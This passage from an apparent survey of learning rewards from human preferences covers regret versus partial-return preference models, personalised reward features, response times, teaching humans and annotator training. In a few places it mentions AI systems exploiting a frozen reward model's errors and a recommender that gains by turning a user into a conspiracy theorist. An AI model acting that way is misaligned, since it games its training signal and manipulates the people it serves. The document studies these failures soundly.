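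A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can also get the average reward wrong. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a case in which people appear indifferent in the data, although one reply has the highest average reward. A simpler example has only two replies. If a third of people prefer A by 4 units and the rest prefer B by 1, A's average lead is 0.67. But however strongly the first group prefers A, they can choose it at most 100% of the time, so A wins only 51% of comparisons and the fitted lead is 0.03.

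More labels from the same people would not help here. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long people take to answer, since a quick answer suggests a strong preference. This can recover the average preference without additional answers, even when annotators are anonymous. But the experts and the beginners would still get the mixed explanation, even if the average were correct.

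To serve both groups, the system needs information about what each user wants. It could ask users whether they want technical detail, or use reward models fitted to individuals. Where everyone has to accept the same decision, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) combines individual reward models with a voting rule. Fitting individual models requires records of which answers came from the same person, and no voting rule has every property that people might want.

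### Reasons to keep the signal fixed

Updating a reward model makes progress harder to measure. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so a higher score after an update does not necessarily mean a better system. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the original system averaged 0. This makes the starting points comparable, but it does not ensure that two reward models reward the same qualities.

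A fixed reward model is also easier to audit, because anyone can recalculate a disputed score and any fault found in the model will remain there. In the counselling experiment, the retrained reward model had almost the same accuracy as the old one but mostly different weaknesses, so a list of the old model's faults would have been of little use for checking the new one.

Frequent updates can also make training unstable. Several of the methods that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared with their own oscillated or got worse as they received more preferences, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour. Someone using such a method would have to stop at a good moment, but could not identify that moment without access to the true reward.

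Finally, a system cannot change a frozen target. If the recommender system in the earlier example had trained only on a frozen model of Bob's original preferences, it would have gained nothing by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Similarly, under a fixed rule that everything must be a proper noun, failures still count after the people who wrote the rule have got used to them. But a system can still exploit a frozen model's errors, and the model won't reflect any change of mind that Bob would stand by.

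These advantages matter most for measuring a system, while the failures described above come mainly from training against a frozen model. Training and measurement can use different signals. Baldo and colleagues kept changing the penalties during training but judged the results with a fixed benchmark. Without that benchmark, they could not have seen that the original training was making the counsellor worse.

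If the scoring criteria also have to change, a team can score both the old and new systems with both the old and new judges. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell a change in the system from a change in the judge. In one test, a language model judge gets stricter instructions, including to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. Suppose the old judge gives the old system 3.0 and the new system 3.2, while the stricter judge gives them 2.5 and 2.7. Both judges score the new system 0.2 higher, but comparing the old judge's score for the old system with the stricter judge's score for the new one would suggest that the system had got worse by 0.3.

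## Changing the model to fit the way people answer

New labels keep a reward model up to date, but an algorithm that uses the wrong preference model will misinterpret them as it did the old ones. Researchers have therefore looked for preference models that better describe how people answer.

### Judging a clip by its rewards or by its decisions

When people compare short clips of behaviour, the usual preference model adds up the rewards in each clip. This sum is the clip's partial return, and the model is

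P(A preferred to B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that a perfect player could still collect from a given position. People should then tend to choose the clip with less regret:

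P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and earns 50 points at its destination, which is six moves away. On path A, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins on the last square. On path B, it drives three moves towards the destination. A perfect player would drive straight there, so V(start) is 50 − 6 = 44.

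| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the destination | 9 | 3 |
| V(end) | 41 | 47 |
| Regret | 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |

Someone who judges by partial return will choose A 88 times in 100, while someone who judges by regret will choose it only twice. The regret of 4 comes from the detour and equals six extra moves minus two coins.

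The wrong preference model would distort the estimated value of a coin. Suppose people choose by regret and pick B 98 times in 100, but the algorithm assumes partial return. Both paths contain three moves, so the moves cancel out and only the coins can account for the preference. The algorithm then estimates that each coin is worth −2. If people instead choose by partial return and the algorithm assumes regret, it estimates that a coin is worth 4, even if it already has the right values for moves and the destination. Regret is therefore an improvement over partial return only if people really do judge decisions.

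The cancellation causes another problem for partial return. If the algorithm changed the reward for a move from −1 to +1, the partial return model would predict the same choices between clips of equal length, but a van trained on this reward would maximise it by driving around for ever. Under the regret model, the change would alter the predictions.

When luck affects the result, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the expected result of each action, so buying a winning lottery ticket and buying a losing one have the same regret. For example, a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize is better than a safe option worth 0 if the prize is 11, but worse if it is 9. A person who judges clips by their outcomes and never makes a mistake prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss in both cases, so we can't tell from their answers which prize it is.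 A person who judges decisions prefers either outcome of the gamble to the safe option when the prize is 11, and the safe option to either outcome when it is 9.

Knox and colleagues prove a result about identifiability, which is whether the data could in principle single out one explanation. They assume unlimited answers that follow the regret model and cover every pair of clips of a given length. Any reward function that fits these answers as well as possible then has the same optimal behaviour as the true one. The proof relies on regret never being negative, and being zero only for clips in which every decision is optimal. Two reward functions that fit the same answers must rank the same clips at the top, so the same decisions are optimal under both. The partial-return model lacks this guarantee if people never make mistakes, if episodes can vary in length, or if clips last a single step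 and the algorithm does not know how much future rewards count.

To find out which model describes people better, the researchers showed online workers pairs of clips of a van on a 10-by-10 grid. They had first taught the workers what each event was worth in dollars, so the true reward function was known. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 workers. On answers held back for testing, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, which means it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 (54%), and guessing would give 0.69 (50%). The regret model described people's choices better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

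The difference mattered most when data were scarce. Both models led to near-optimal driving when they learned from about 180 answers or more, but with 18 to 90 answers the regret model did so more often. If anything, the comparison favoured the partial return model, because the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help it. Without those data, it produced worse driving than random moves.

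The regret model has its own drawbacks. V depends on the rewards that the algorithm is trying to estimate, so each new estimate changes what a perfect player would do. Knox and colleagues used an approximation to avoid recalculating V every time. The model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. People may also be able to judge either way, which is why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tried to train them.

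The partial return and regret models predict the same preferences when both clips start from the same position, both run to the end of the task, and actions have predictable results. Two complete chatbot replies to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. The choice of model therefore matters more for robots, games and long conversations than for single replies.

### Models that adjust to one person

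Both of these preference models use the same reward function for everyone. The experts and beginners in the previous section wanted different explanations, so they would each need their own reward model. But few users would answer enough questions to train one from scratch.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reduce the number of answers by splitting the reward model into a shared part and a personal part:

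reward for person h = w₁(h) × φ₁ + w₂(h) × φ₂ + …

The features φ describe the reply and are the same for everyone, while the weights w describe how much person h cares about each feature. A neural network learns the features from many people's comparisons, using an anonymous label that shows which comparisons came from the same person. For a new user, the algorithm keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights, by ordinary logistic regression.

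In the earlier example, the features could be technical detail and ease of reading. The technical explanation would score 4 and 0, the mixed one 2.5 and 2.5, and the plain one 0 and 4. Experts would have weights of 1 and 0, and beginners 0 and 1. A new user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would value the three explanations at 3.2, 2.5 and 0.8. The algorithm has to learn only two numbers to choose the right explanation for this user, even if nobody in the original data had the same tastes.

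Barreto and colleagues also examined how many people such a model should learn from. For a given model, they limit the gap between its average loss on the training data and its average loss on the whole population. With m people who give n answers each, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is how much the loss varies from answer to answer for the same person, and B is how much the average loss varies between people. Collecting more answers from each person shrinks only W/n. The table shows the limit for the invented values W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, with losses between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05.

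| People | Answers from each | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

The first three rows each use 1,000 answers, but the limit is much lower when those answers come from more people. Unlimited answers from 100 people are less useful than one answer from each of 1,000 people. In practice, each person must give enough additional answers for the algorithm to estimate their weights.

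The experiments used a public collection of about 60,000 pairs of chatbot replies and simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as length or the number of adverbs. After ten answers from a new user, the method predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time, and thirty answers were enough for most of the benefit. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten answers in their prompts, though newer models might do better. Barreto and colleagues also tried the method with features learned without the labels for individual people, but its predictions were then no better than those of a model that treated everyone alike.

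These simulated users suited the method because their rewards really were weighted sums of features. In a more realistic test, existing reward models, each trained on real people's preferences, stood in for users. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but the researchers kept only comparisons on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority. These experiments don't show how well the method adapts to an individual person.

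*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) responds to disagreement differently, by training four reward models together and combining their scores with weights that depend on the clip being judged. This method had the highest average results in each of three groups of simulated robot tasks, though not the best result in every task. It makes training on conflicting answers more reliable, but it does not personalise the reward. The weights do not depend on the person, so two people who want different things from the same clip still get the same reward.

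### Learning a person's reward function from examples

A model can also adapt to a person while its weights stay fixed. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, a list of comparisons that a person has already made, and it predicts the person's next choice. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* describes another model that adapts to example comparisons this way, and represents each preference probability by a range of likely values.

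Sun and colleagues found a systematic error when the examples contain only choices. Their simplified transformer records a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1, weights these values by the options' features, averages them, and multiplies the result by numbers fixed in training.

For example, two people might always compare the same two options. For the first person, the reward difference is 1, so they choose the better option 73 times in 100 and the average is 0.46. For the second, the difference is 4, so they choose it 98 times in 100 and the average is 0.96. The second preference is four times as strong, but the average is only about twice as high. Multiplying the average by 2.16 gives the correct difference for the first person, but gives 2.1 instead of 4 for the second. The model then predicts that the second person will choose the better option only 89 times in 100,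 and more examples would not correct the error.

Response times can remove it. Sun and colleagues use a standard psychological model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold, usually sooner when the preference is strong. If u is the reward difference,

average choice = tanh(u/2)

average response time = tanh(u/2) / 2u

Dividing the first by the second gives 2u. For the two people above, the average times are 0.23 and 0.12, and the ratios are 2 and 8. Half of each ratio is the correct reward difference, so the same multiplier now works for everyone.

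The rates of 73 and 98 in 100 distinguish the two people, and an algorithm that applied the inverse of the logistic function would recover both differences exactly. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far in presenting the error as a fundamental limit on what can be learned from choices. Their proof concerns a transformer that can only multiply by fixed numbers. A larger network might learn the inverse, although a small one, GPT-2, had the same difficulty in simulations. Using choices alone, GPT-2's accuracy was 92.5% for people like those in its training data and 69.4% for people with different preferences. With response times, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%.

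The researchers also used records of 42 real people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 example choices from people outside the training data, accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. This gain is useful, but response times also depend on distraction and on how long the options take to read. The theory averages response times over many people with identical preferences, whereas a real service would usually have one noisy time for each answer.

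Neither personal weights nor response times show why a person chose a reply. In the earlier example of the two chatbot replies, a personal model could learn that someone's choices favour long replies by 1.5 units. It would then reproduce that bias more faithfully, unless the designer had decided length should not count.

### When people answer in order to teach

People who know that a machine is learning from them may not choose what they like best, much like the annotators who overrode their own judgement. Treating their answers as ordinary preferences would then misinterpret them.

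Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning from people as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The person therefore has a reason to act informatively, and the robot has a reason to learn from those actions. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises their proof that a person who acts as they would alone does not play optimally. The person can do better by giving up a little reward at the start if this lets the robot act on better information later.

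This assumes that the robot interprets the lesson correctly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares literal people, who act only to get what they want, with people who choose informative actions. In its main example, a robot knows that the pavement is allowed and watches someone walk to infer whether the grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal person uses each half of the time, but a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

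Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. If it assumes a teacher, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. So if grass is allowed and a literal person happens to choose the pavement, a robot that assumes a teacher becomes certain, wrongly, that grass is forbidden.

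The table shows the robot's average squared error, where 0 is perfect, when the grass is allowed half of the time.

| | Robot assumes a literal person | Robot assumes a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The person teaches | 0.06 | 0 |
| The person is literal | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Both mistakes reduce performance, but mistaking a literal person for a teacher reduces it more. Milli and Dragan prove that, in a game with a shared payoff, mistaking a teacher for a literal person is never the worse mistake. Their proof compares both mistakes with a baseline in which the person is literal and the robot correctly assumes so. A teacher paired with that same robot does at least as well as the baseline, because teaching means improving on literal behaviour for a robot that assumes a literal person. A literal person paired with a robot that assumes a teacher does no better than the baseline, because the robot misinterprets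 their behaviour.

The theorem does not settle which assumption to make, because the robot's assumption could also be correct. In the grass example, assuming that the person is teaching gives a lower average error if more than 60% of people teach. Milli and Dragan therefore used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles that were either safe or deducted 2 points. In half of the conditions, participants simply played. In the other half, they were told that someone else would watch them, work out which colours were safe and earn them a bonus. These participants visited more of the safe colours, and sometimes went round in circles on them.

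Simulated robots then inferred which of eight possible reward functions each participant had. As expected, the robot that assumed people were literal did better with literal participants. It also did slightly better with participants who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the teachers followed the theoretical model exactly, the robot that assumed people were teaching did better.

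Real teachers evidently differed from the model. Only 70% of the people told to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, because at 90% the first robot would still have been more accurate. Other, unidentified differences between people and the model must explain the rest. The finding comes from one small task and one model of teaching, but it shows that a more sophisticated model of people can be more fragile. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may work better if people find them easier to teach, which would shift some of the adaptation back to the person.

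### When better predictions lead to worse inferences

Giving the robot a model that predicts people more accurately does not necessarily improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and teaching models. It fitted the participants far better than either model alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also constructed a case in which a better predictive model makes inference worse.

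To illustrate the case with invented details, suppose some people are walking to a café and others to a library. Only café visitors ever turn left, only library visitors ever turn right, and both sometimes go straight on. In nine recorded trips, one of the three café visitors and two of the six library visitors went straight on, and the rest turned. Model 1 gives both groups a one-in-three chance of going straight on, which matches the records. Model 2 wrongly gives library visitors a two-in-three chance, which makes the recorded routes a quarter as probable as under Model 1.

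Now an algorithm has to infer the destination from the route, starting from even odds. A left or right turn reveals the destination under both models. When someone goes straight on, the odds stay even under model 1, but the library has a two-in-three chance under model 2. Two of the three people who went straight on were going to the library, so model 2 gives the true destinations of all nine trips a higher joint probability (0.148, against 0.125 under model 1).

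Model 2 does better here only because its error offsets one in the algorithm, which starts from even odds although library visitors are twice as common. With the right starting odds, model 1 would do just as well. But real systems contain many imperfect assumptions, and improving one can remove an error that was offsetting another. A lower test loss is therefore not enough to show that a preference model is better for learning rewards. To guard against this problem, Knox and colleagues also measured how well the van drove under the rewards each model had learned.

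### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Each of these methods relies on an assumption about how people turn their wants into answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the data alone are not enough to learn both how people do this and the reward function.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes, so it serves as the encoder. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). If someone always picks the longer of two chatbot replies, all of the following descriptions fit.

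| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the reply with the highest reward | 1 for the longer reply, 0 for the other |
| Picks the reply with the lowest reward | −1 for the longer reply, 0 for the other |
| Picks the longer reply whatever the rewards are | 0 for every reply |
| Prefers useful replies, but has an overwhelming bias towards length | Higher for more useful replies |

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, even if it is only a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour. More observations do not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict everything the person will do. The problem is worse than not knowing the scale of the rewards, which does not affect what is best for the person. Whatever a machine does for the person, some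 reward function that fits the behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one. Similarly, in Waggoner's result about muscle interfaces, different rules for the user produce the same encoder estimates.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour can also produce the behaviour, with one more instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The shortest program for the behaviour is therefore at most barely longer than the shortest one for any pair that fits it. A few more instructions can turn a program for the behaviour into any of the table's first three descriptions. For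 instance, they can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and add a planner that picks the highest reward. These empty descriptions are therefore always close to the simplest that fit the behaviour.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the person's behaviour, so do the reward function −R and a planner that reverses every reward before using it. The two reversals add almost nothing to the length of the program, so an observer who relied on simplicity would have no reason to prefer "this person wants to be healthy and usually acts sensibly" to "this person wants to be ill and consistently gets it wrong".

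The sensible description is probably more complicated than the empty ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. The sensible description has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. The behaviour doesn't contain any of this information. The argument also depends on the programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the sensible description is very short, though they would already need to know that description to do so.

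### What assumptions and extra evidence can add

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Given a few such assumptions about planners and rewards, an algorithm might be able to learn the rest from data.

The theorem about regret shows how much a strong assumption can achieve. If we assume that people prefer clips with less regret, their answers rule out the reversed reward function, under which they would be choosing the worse clip. Similarly, the information that response times add is useful only with an assumption about how people reach decisions. Under the conditions that Hong and colleagues describe, the assumptions need not be perfect.

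An experimenter can also find evidence of some mistakes outside a person's choices. If someone chooses badly because they are wrong about how the world works, the experimenter can ask them what they believe. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial that asked 211 people to help plan routes past holes in the ground for a character called Elfie. Everyone had the same goal, to get Elfie to a cookie without falling. Half read that the ground was stable, and half read that it was slippery near the edges. They never saw Elfie move, so they could not find out which was true.

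Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip, then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to interrupt a plan. On maps showing grass, the message about stable ground lowered perceived risk by 1.3 standard deviations. It also shifted people's feedback towards the shorter routes by about one standard deviation, and the change in perceived risk accounted for a little over half of this shift. On maps showing ice, the shift was similar, but perceived risk accounted for only about a third of it. The researchers found no significant differences between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would not avoid the problem.

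Participants were randomly assigned to messages, so the trial is strong evidence that the messages changed the feedback. The role of beliefs is less certain, because participants who thought the edges were dangerous may have differed in other ways from those who did not, and some may have given the feedback they thought the message called for. The messages were also blunter than most real misunderstandings.

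A mistaken belief can corrupt a reward estimate. Suppose a route along the edge takes 6 moves and a detour takes 10, and a person loses 1 point for each move and 100 for a fall. On stable ground the short route is better by 4 points. Someone who believes it carries a 10% risk of falling expects to lose 16 points on it, so they prefer the detour by 6. To explain that preference, an algorithm that assumes they know the ground is stable has to wrongly infer a reward of 10 points for something along the detour. It doesn't need that extra reward if it takes their belief into account.

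Shaheen and colleagues cite methods that estimate beliefs and rewards together from behaviour. These methods still need an assumption about how people plan, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give. A person who avoids the edge might mistakenly believe the ground is unstable, or might simply dislike heights. Asking them about the risk helps to separate these explanations, as does telling them the ground is stable and seeing whether their answer changes. If they still prefer the detour, a mistaken belief about the ground is a less likely reason.

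## Training people to answer as the model expects

All of these methods let people answer as they like and then fit a model to their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead chose a preference model and tried to get people to answer according to it. In neural-interface terms, they kept the decoder fixed and tried to change the encoder. They wanted to change the rule people use to turn what they want into a choice, without changing what they want.

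Even an improved preference model leaves some mismatch with how people answer, and the most accurate model may not be the most useful. An engineer might prefer people to answer by a rule, such as partial return, that needs fewer comparisons or simpler calculations.

### The delivery game and two tests

The experiments used the van game from Knox and colleagues' study, with the same points for moves, coins and the destination as in the earlier example. Players lose an extra point for driving on brick, 1 for a roadblock, and 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ends the game. Online workers learned these values by driving the van around practice maps, then compared pairs of short clips, most of them three moves long. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group they steered towards a particular preference model.

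They then ran two tests. In the first, they checked whether the steered group's answers fitted the target model better than the control group's. Participants had learned the rewards, so the researchers could calculate each clip's partial return and regret, and then how probable the answers were under each model. They also counted how often people chose the clip that the target model ranked higher.

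The other test was whether the answers led to a better reward function. The researchers divided each group's answers into equal sets, fitted a reward function to each set and worked out how a van would drive to maximise it. They scored the driving as

(van's score − random driver's score) / (best possible score − random driver's score)

and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. If random driving averaged −20 and perfect driving 40, the van would need more than 34. This test compared how often each group's answers led to near-optimal driving, without a test of statistical significance.

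| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (steered, control) | Control answers matching the target | Steered answers matching the target | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number | Partial return | 39, 42 | 49% | 75% | Better |
| | Regret | 43, 42 | 56% | 76% | Better |
| Taught the rule | Partial return | 10, 10 | 54% | 76% | Poor |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | 69% | 75% | Better |
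| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60% | 86% | Better |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | 73% | 73% | Better |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 55% | 65% | Better |
| | Regret | 9, 9 | 70% | 69% | Better |
| Reworded the question in a game with chance events | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 68% | 69% | Better |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | 66% | 61% | Mixed |

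### Displaying the numbers and teaching the rule

In the first experiment, people saw a number beside each clip. The partial return group saw the clip's score. The regret group saw, under the label "opportunity cost", how much the van's moves had reduced the best score it could still get. Nobody told either group to use these numbers, but each group's answers shifted towards its target model (p < 0.01).

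This was a proof of concept, because the display requires the reward function that the answers are supposed to reveal. The groups also judged different pairs of clips. Pairs in which one clip ended early made up 46% of the comparisons in the partial return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. Such pairs are particularly informative under the partial return model, so their larger share may explain part of the partial return group's advantage in the second test.

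In the next experiment, people learned the rule and then judged pairs without seeing the numbers. Trainees learned to calculate the relevant quantity and practised each calculation on three clips. They judged six pairs without guidance, worked through an example, judged six more with feedback, and read about mistakes to avoid. The partial return group, for instance, learned not to base a choice on how promising a path looked for later. After six final practice pairs, trainees judged 50 pairs on a new map without help.

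The answers again shifted towards both models (p < 0.01). The training roughly doubled the length of a session, from 15 minutes to 30. This estimate is based on pay, since the researchers aimed for $15 an hour and paid $7.50 for this study and $3.75 for a later one without the training.

Several features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain. The trained groups also got different questions from the control group, so the result combines the effects of training and wording. The control group was asked which path they preferred, the partial return group which path had the highest "score so far", and the regret group which had the highest "biggest possible final score". The significance tests also treated each person's 50 answers as independent. With ten people in a group, one unusual participant accounts for a tenth of the group's data.

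The researchers also excluded and replaced anyone who did badly on a comprehension survey or preferred a clip that ended with hitting a sheep. This removed 9 of the 19 people in each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Because these checks came after the training, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

### Taking the rule to a new game

In practice, nobody could train annotators on the task of interest, because its reward function is unknown. Annotators would have to learn the rule on a practice task and then apply it to the real one. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people with the delivery game and then introduced a game about a spaceship travelling to Earth. Each move lost players 5 points, or 15 in an asteroid field, and each gold nugget earned them 3.

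People trained on partial return applied it successfully in the new game, but training on regret made no measurable difference. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for the partial return group (1 is very easy, 7 is very difficult). The regret group also rated their own skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant.

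A rating of 2.4 is close to "very easy", so the evidence for fatigue is weak. The skill ratings suggest a simpler explanation, that regret is harder to calculate. People have to find the best route on an unfamiliar map, whereas for partial return they only add up what happened in the clip. The control group's answers also matched the regret model 73% of the time without training, which left less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, which people seem to do naturally, but they have not tested this.

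### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes almost no effort. In the next experiment, no group learned a rule. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The partial return wording had a modest effect (p < 0.05), and the regret wording had no significant effect. The researchers had selected the questions by voting among themselves, so other wordings might work better. They had planned for ten people per group but settled for nine per group when they could not find a tenth person who passed the checks for the regret group. In total, they excluded 33 of 60 participants.

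A further experiment added chance to the game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of a randomly chosen tunnel elsewhere on the map. This separates regret from a third preference model, the change in expected return:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

V is again the total reward a perfect player could expect to collect from a given position. Suppose a tunnel leads with equal probability to a place worth 47 points or a place worth 37, and driving on is worth 40. Ignoring the cost of the move, the tunnel is worth 42 on average, so entering it is the right decision, with a regret of 0 wherever the van comes out. The change in expected return is +5 if the van is lucky and −5 if it is not. Someone who judges by regret is therefore indifferent between clips of the two outcomes, but someone who judges by the change in expected return almost always prefers the lucky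 one.

To promote this third model, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers shifted significantly towards regret, but not towards the third model. Perhaps "to start with" made people think about the van's initial decision. The result might also be a fluke, since the researchers were not looking for that effect. The question about decision-making, which was meant to promote regret, again had no significant effect. A team that rewords a question therefore needs to check which model the new answers fit, because the question's intended meaning is a poor guide to how people will answer.

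### When people conform and the learned reward is still poor

People trained on partial return in the delivery game followed the rule well, but a reward function fitted to their answers with the partial return model often led to bad driving because of the choice of clips. As with the van that drives around for ever, comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a mistake that adds the same amount to every step. Comparing clips of different lengths can, because an extra 20 points per step adds 60 to a three-step clip but only 40 to a two-step one, which changes the predicted choice between them.

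The researchers selected many such pairs for the first experiment. For the training experiment, they mostly used random moves to be more realistic, and only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a clip that ended early. To test the explanation, they added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early, with answers calculated from the true rewards. The learned reward then led to near-optimal driving more often for every group and every amount of data. Missing comparisons were therefore at least part of the problem, and training people how to answer could not have supplied them.

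Oddly, the partial return model learned good rewards from the people trained on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to earlier work by Knox and others, which shows that fitting a partial return model to preferences based on regret can score each move by how much worse it is than the best move. A step towards the destination would get 0 and a step away from it −2. These are not the true rewards, but a van that maximises them still drives to the destination. The researchers have not tested whether this explains the result in their own study.

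The two tests also diverged in the other direction. In the spaceship game, training on regret did not make people's answers fit the regret model any better, yet those answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's did. The same happened with the question about decision-making in the ordinary delivery game. Better fit cannot explain these gains, which may be due to chance or to people's remaining errors falling on pairs that mattered less for learning the reward.

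In the lottery example from the previous section, answers based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, and answers based on regret show that buying a ticket was a bad decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also propose using these methods to collect both kinds of answer, so that an algorithm could combine the information from each.

### Whether training changes more than the answers

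The researchers aimed to change how people express a reward function without changing the function itself. In these experiments, however, the instructions supplied the reward function. Participants had no views of their own about virtual coins and sheep, and they earned the same amount whatever they preferred. The study therefore shows that people can apply a given set of values by a different rule, but not whether training would leave someone's own values unchanged, because the researchers didn't measure participants' own values.

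Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues address the related worry that training merely taught people the point values more thoroughly. If so, their answers should have fit both models better. But people trained on partial return gave answers that fit the regret model worse than the control group's did, so they had evidently changed their rule for answering. The evidence is less clear for people trained on regret. Their answers also fit the partial return model somewhat better than the control group's did, so some of their improvement may have come from understanding the game better.

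After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, so many people followed the partial return rule without being convinced by it. This is mildly reassuring about their values, since it suggests that their answers changed more than their opinions. But participants gave no ratings before the training, so the averages don't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

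When people in real preference learning follow a rule without conviction, their answers can hide what they want. In the example of the two chatbot replies, a person who values A but leans towards long replies gives the same answers as a person who values B. Suppose training gets both of them to choose A 73 times in 100. Those answers are accurate for the first person and wrong for the second, but the data look equally good in both cases, so the trainer cannot use a higher conformity score to tell which kind of person is answering.

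A better test would use choices that matter to people and that the training does not mention. For example, an experimenter could record which replies people choose for their own use, train half of the people to rate by a rule, and record everyone's choices again some weeks later. If the trained group's choices changed more than the other group's, the training would have affected more than their ratings.

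### People who change their answers in order to train a machine

Some people adjust their answers without any training because they know that a machine will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

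In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half of them supposedly from another person and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a later session, and displayed a webcam icon as a reminder. These participants rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the 103 people in the control group (p = 0.01), while the two groups treated fair offers alike. Participants received 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

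These people might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. A second experiment therefore compared three groups: 127 people who expected to face the AI they trained, 107 who knew that only others would face it, and a control group of 101. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001) and did not differ significantly from each other, so self-interest does not seem to be the main motive. Treiman and colleagues mention that people may still have hoped that others would return the favour, and that higher stakes might change the result.

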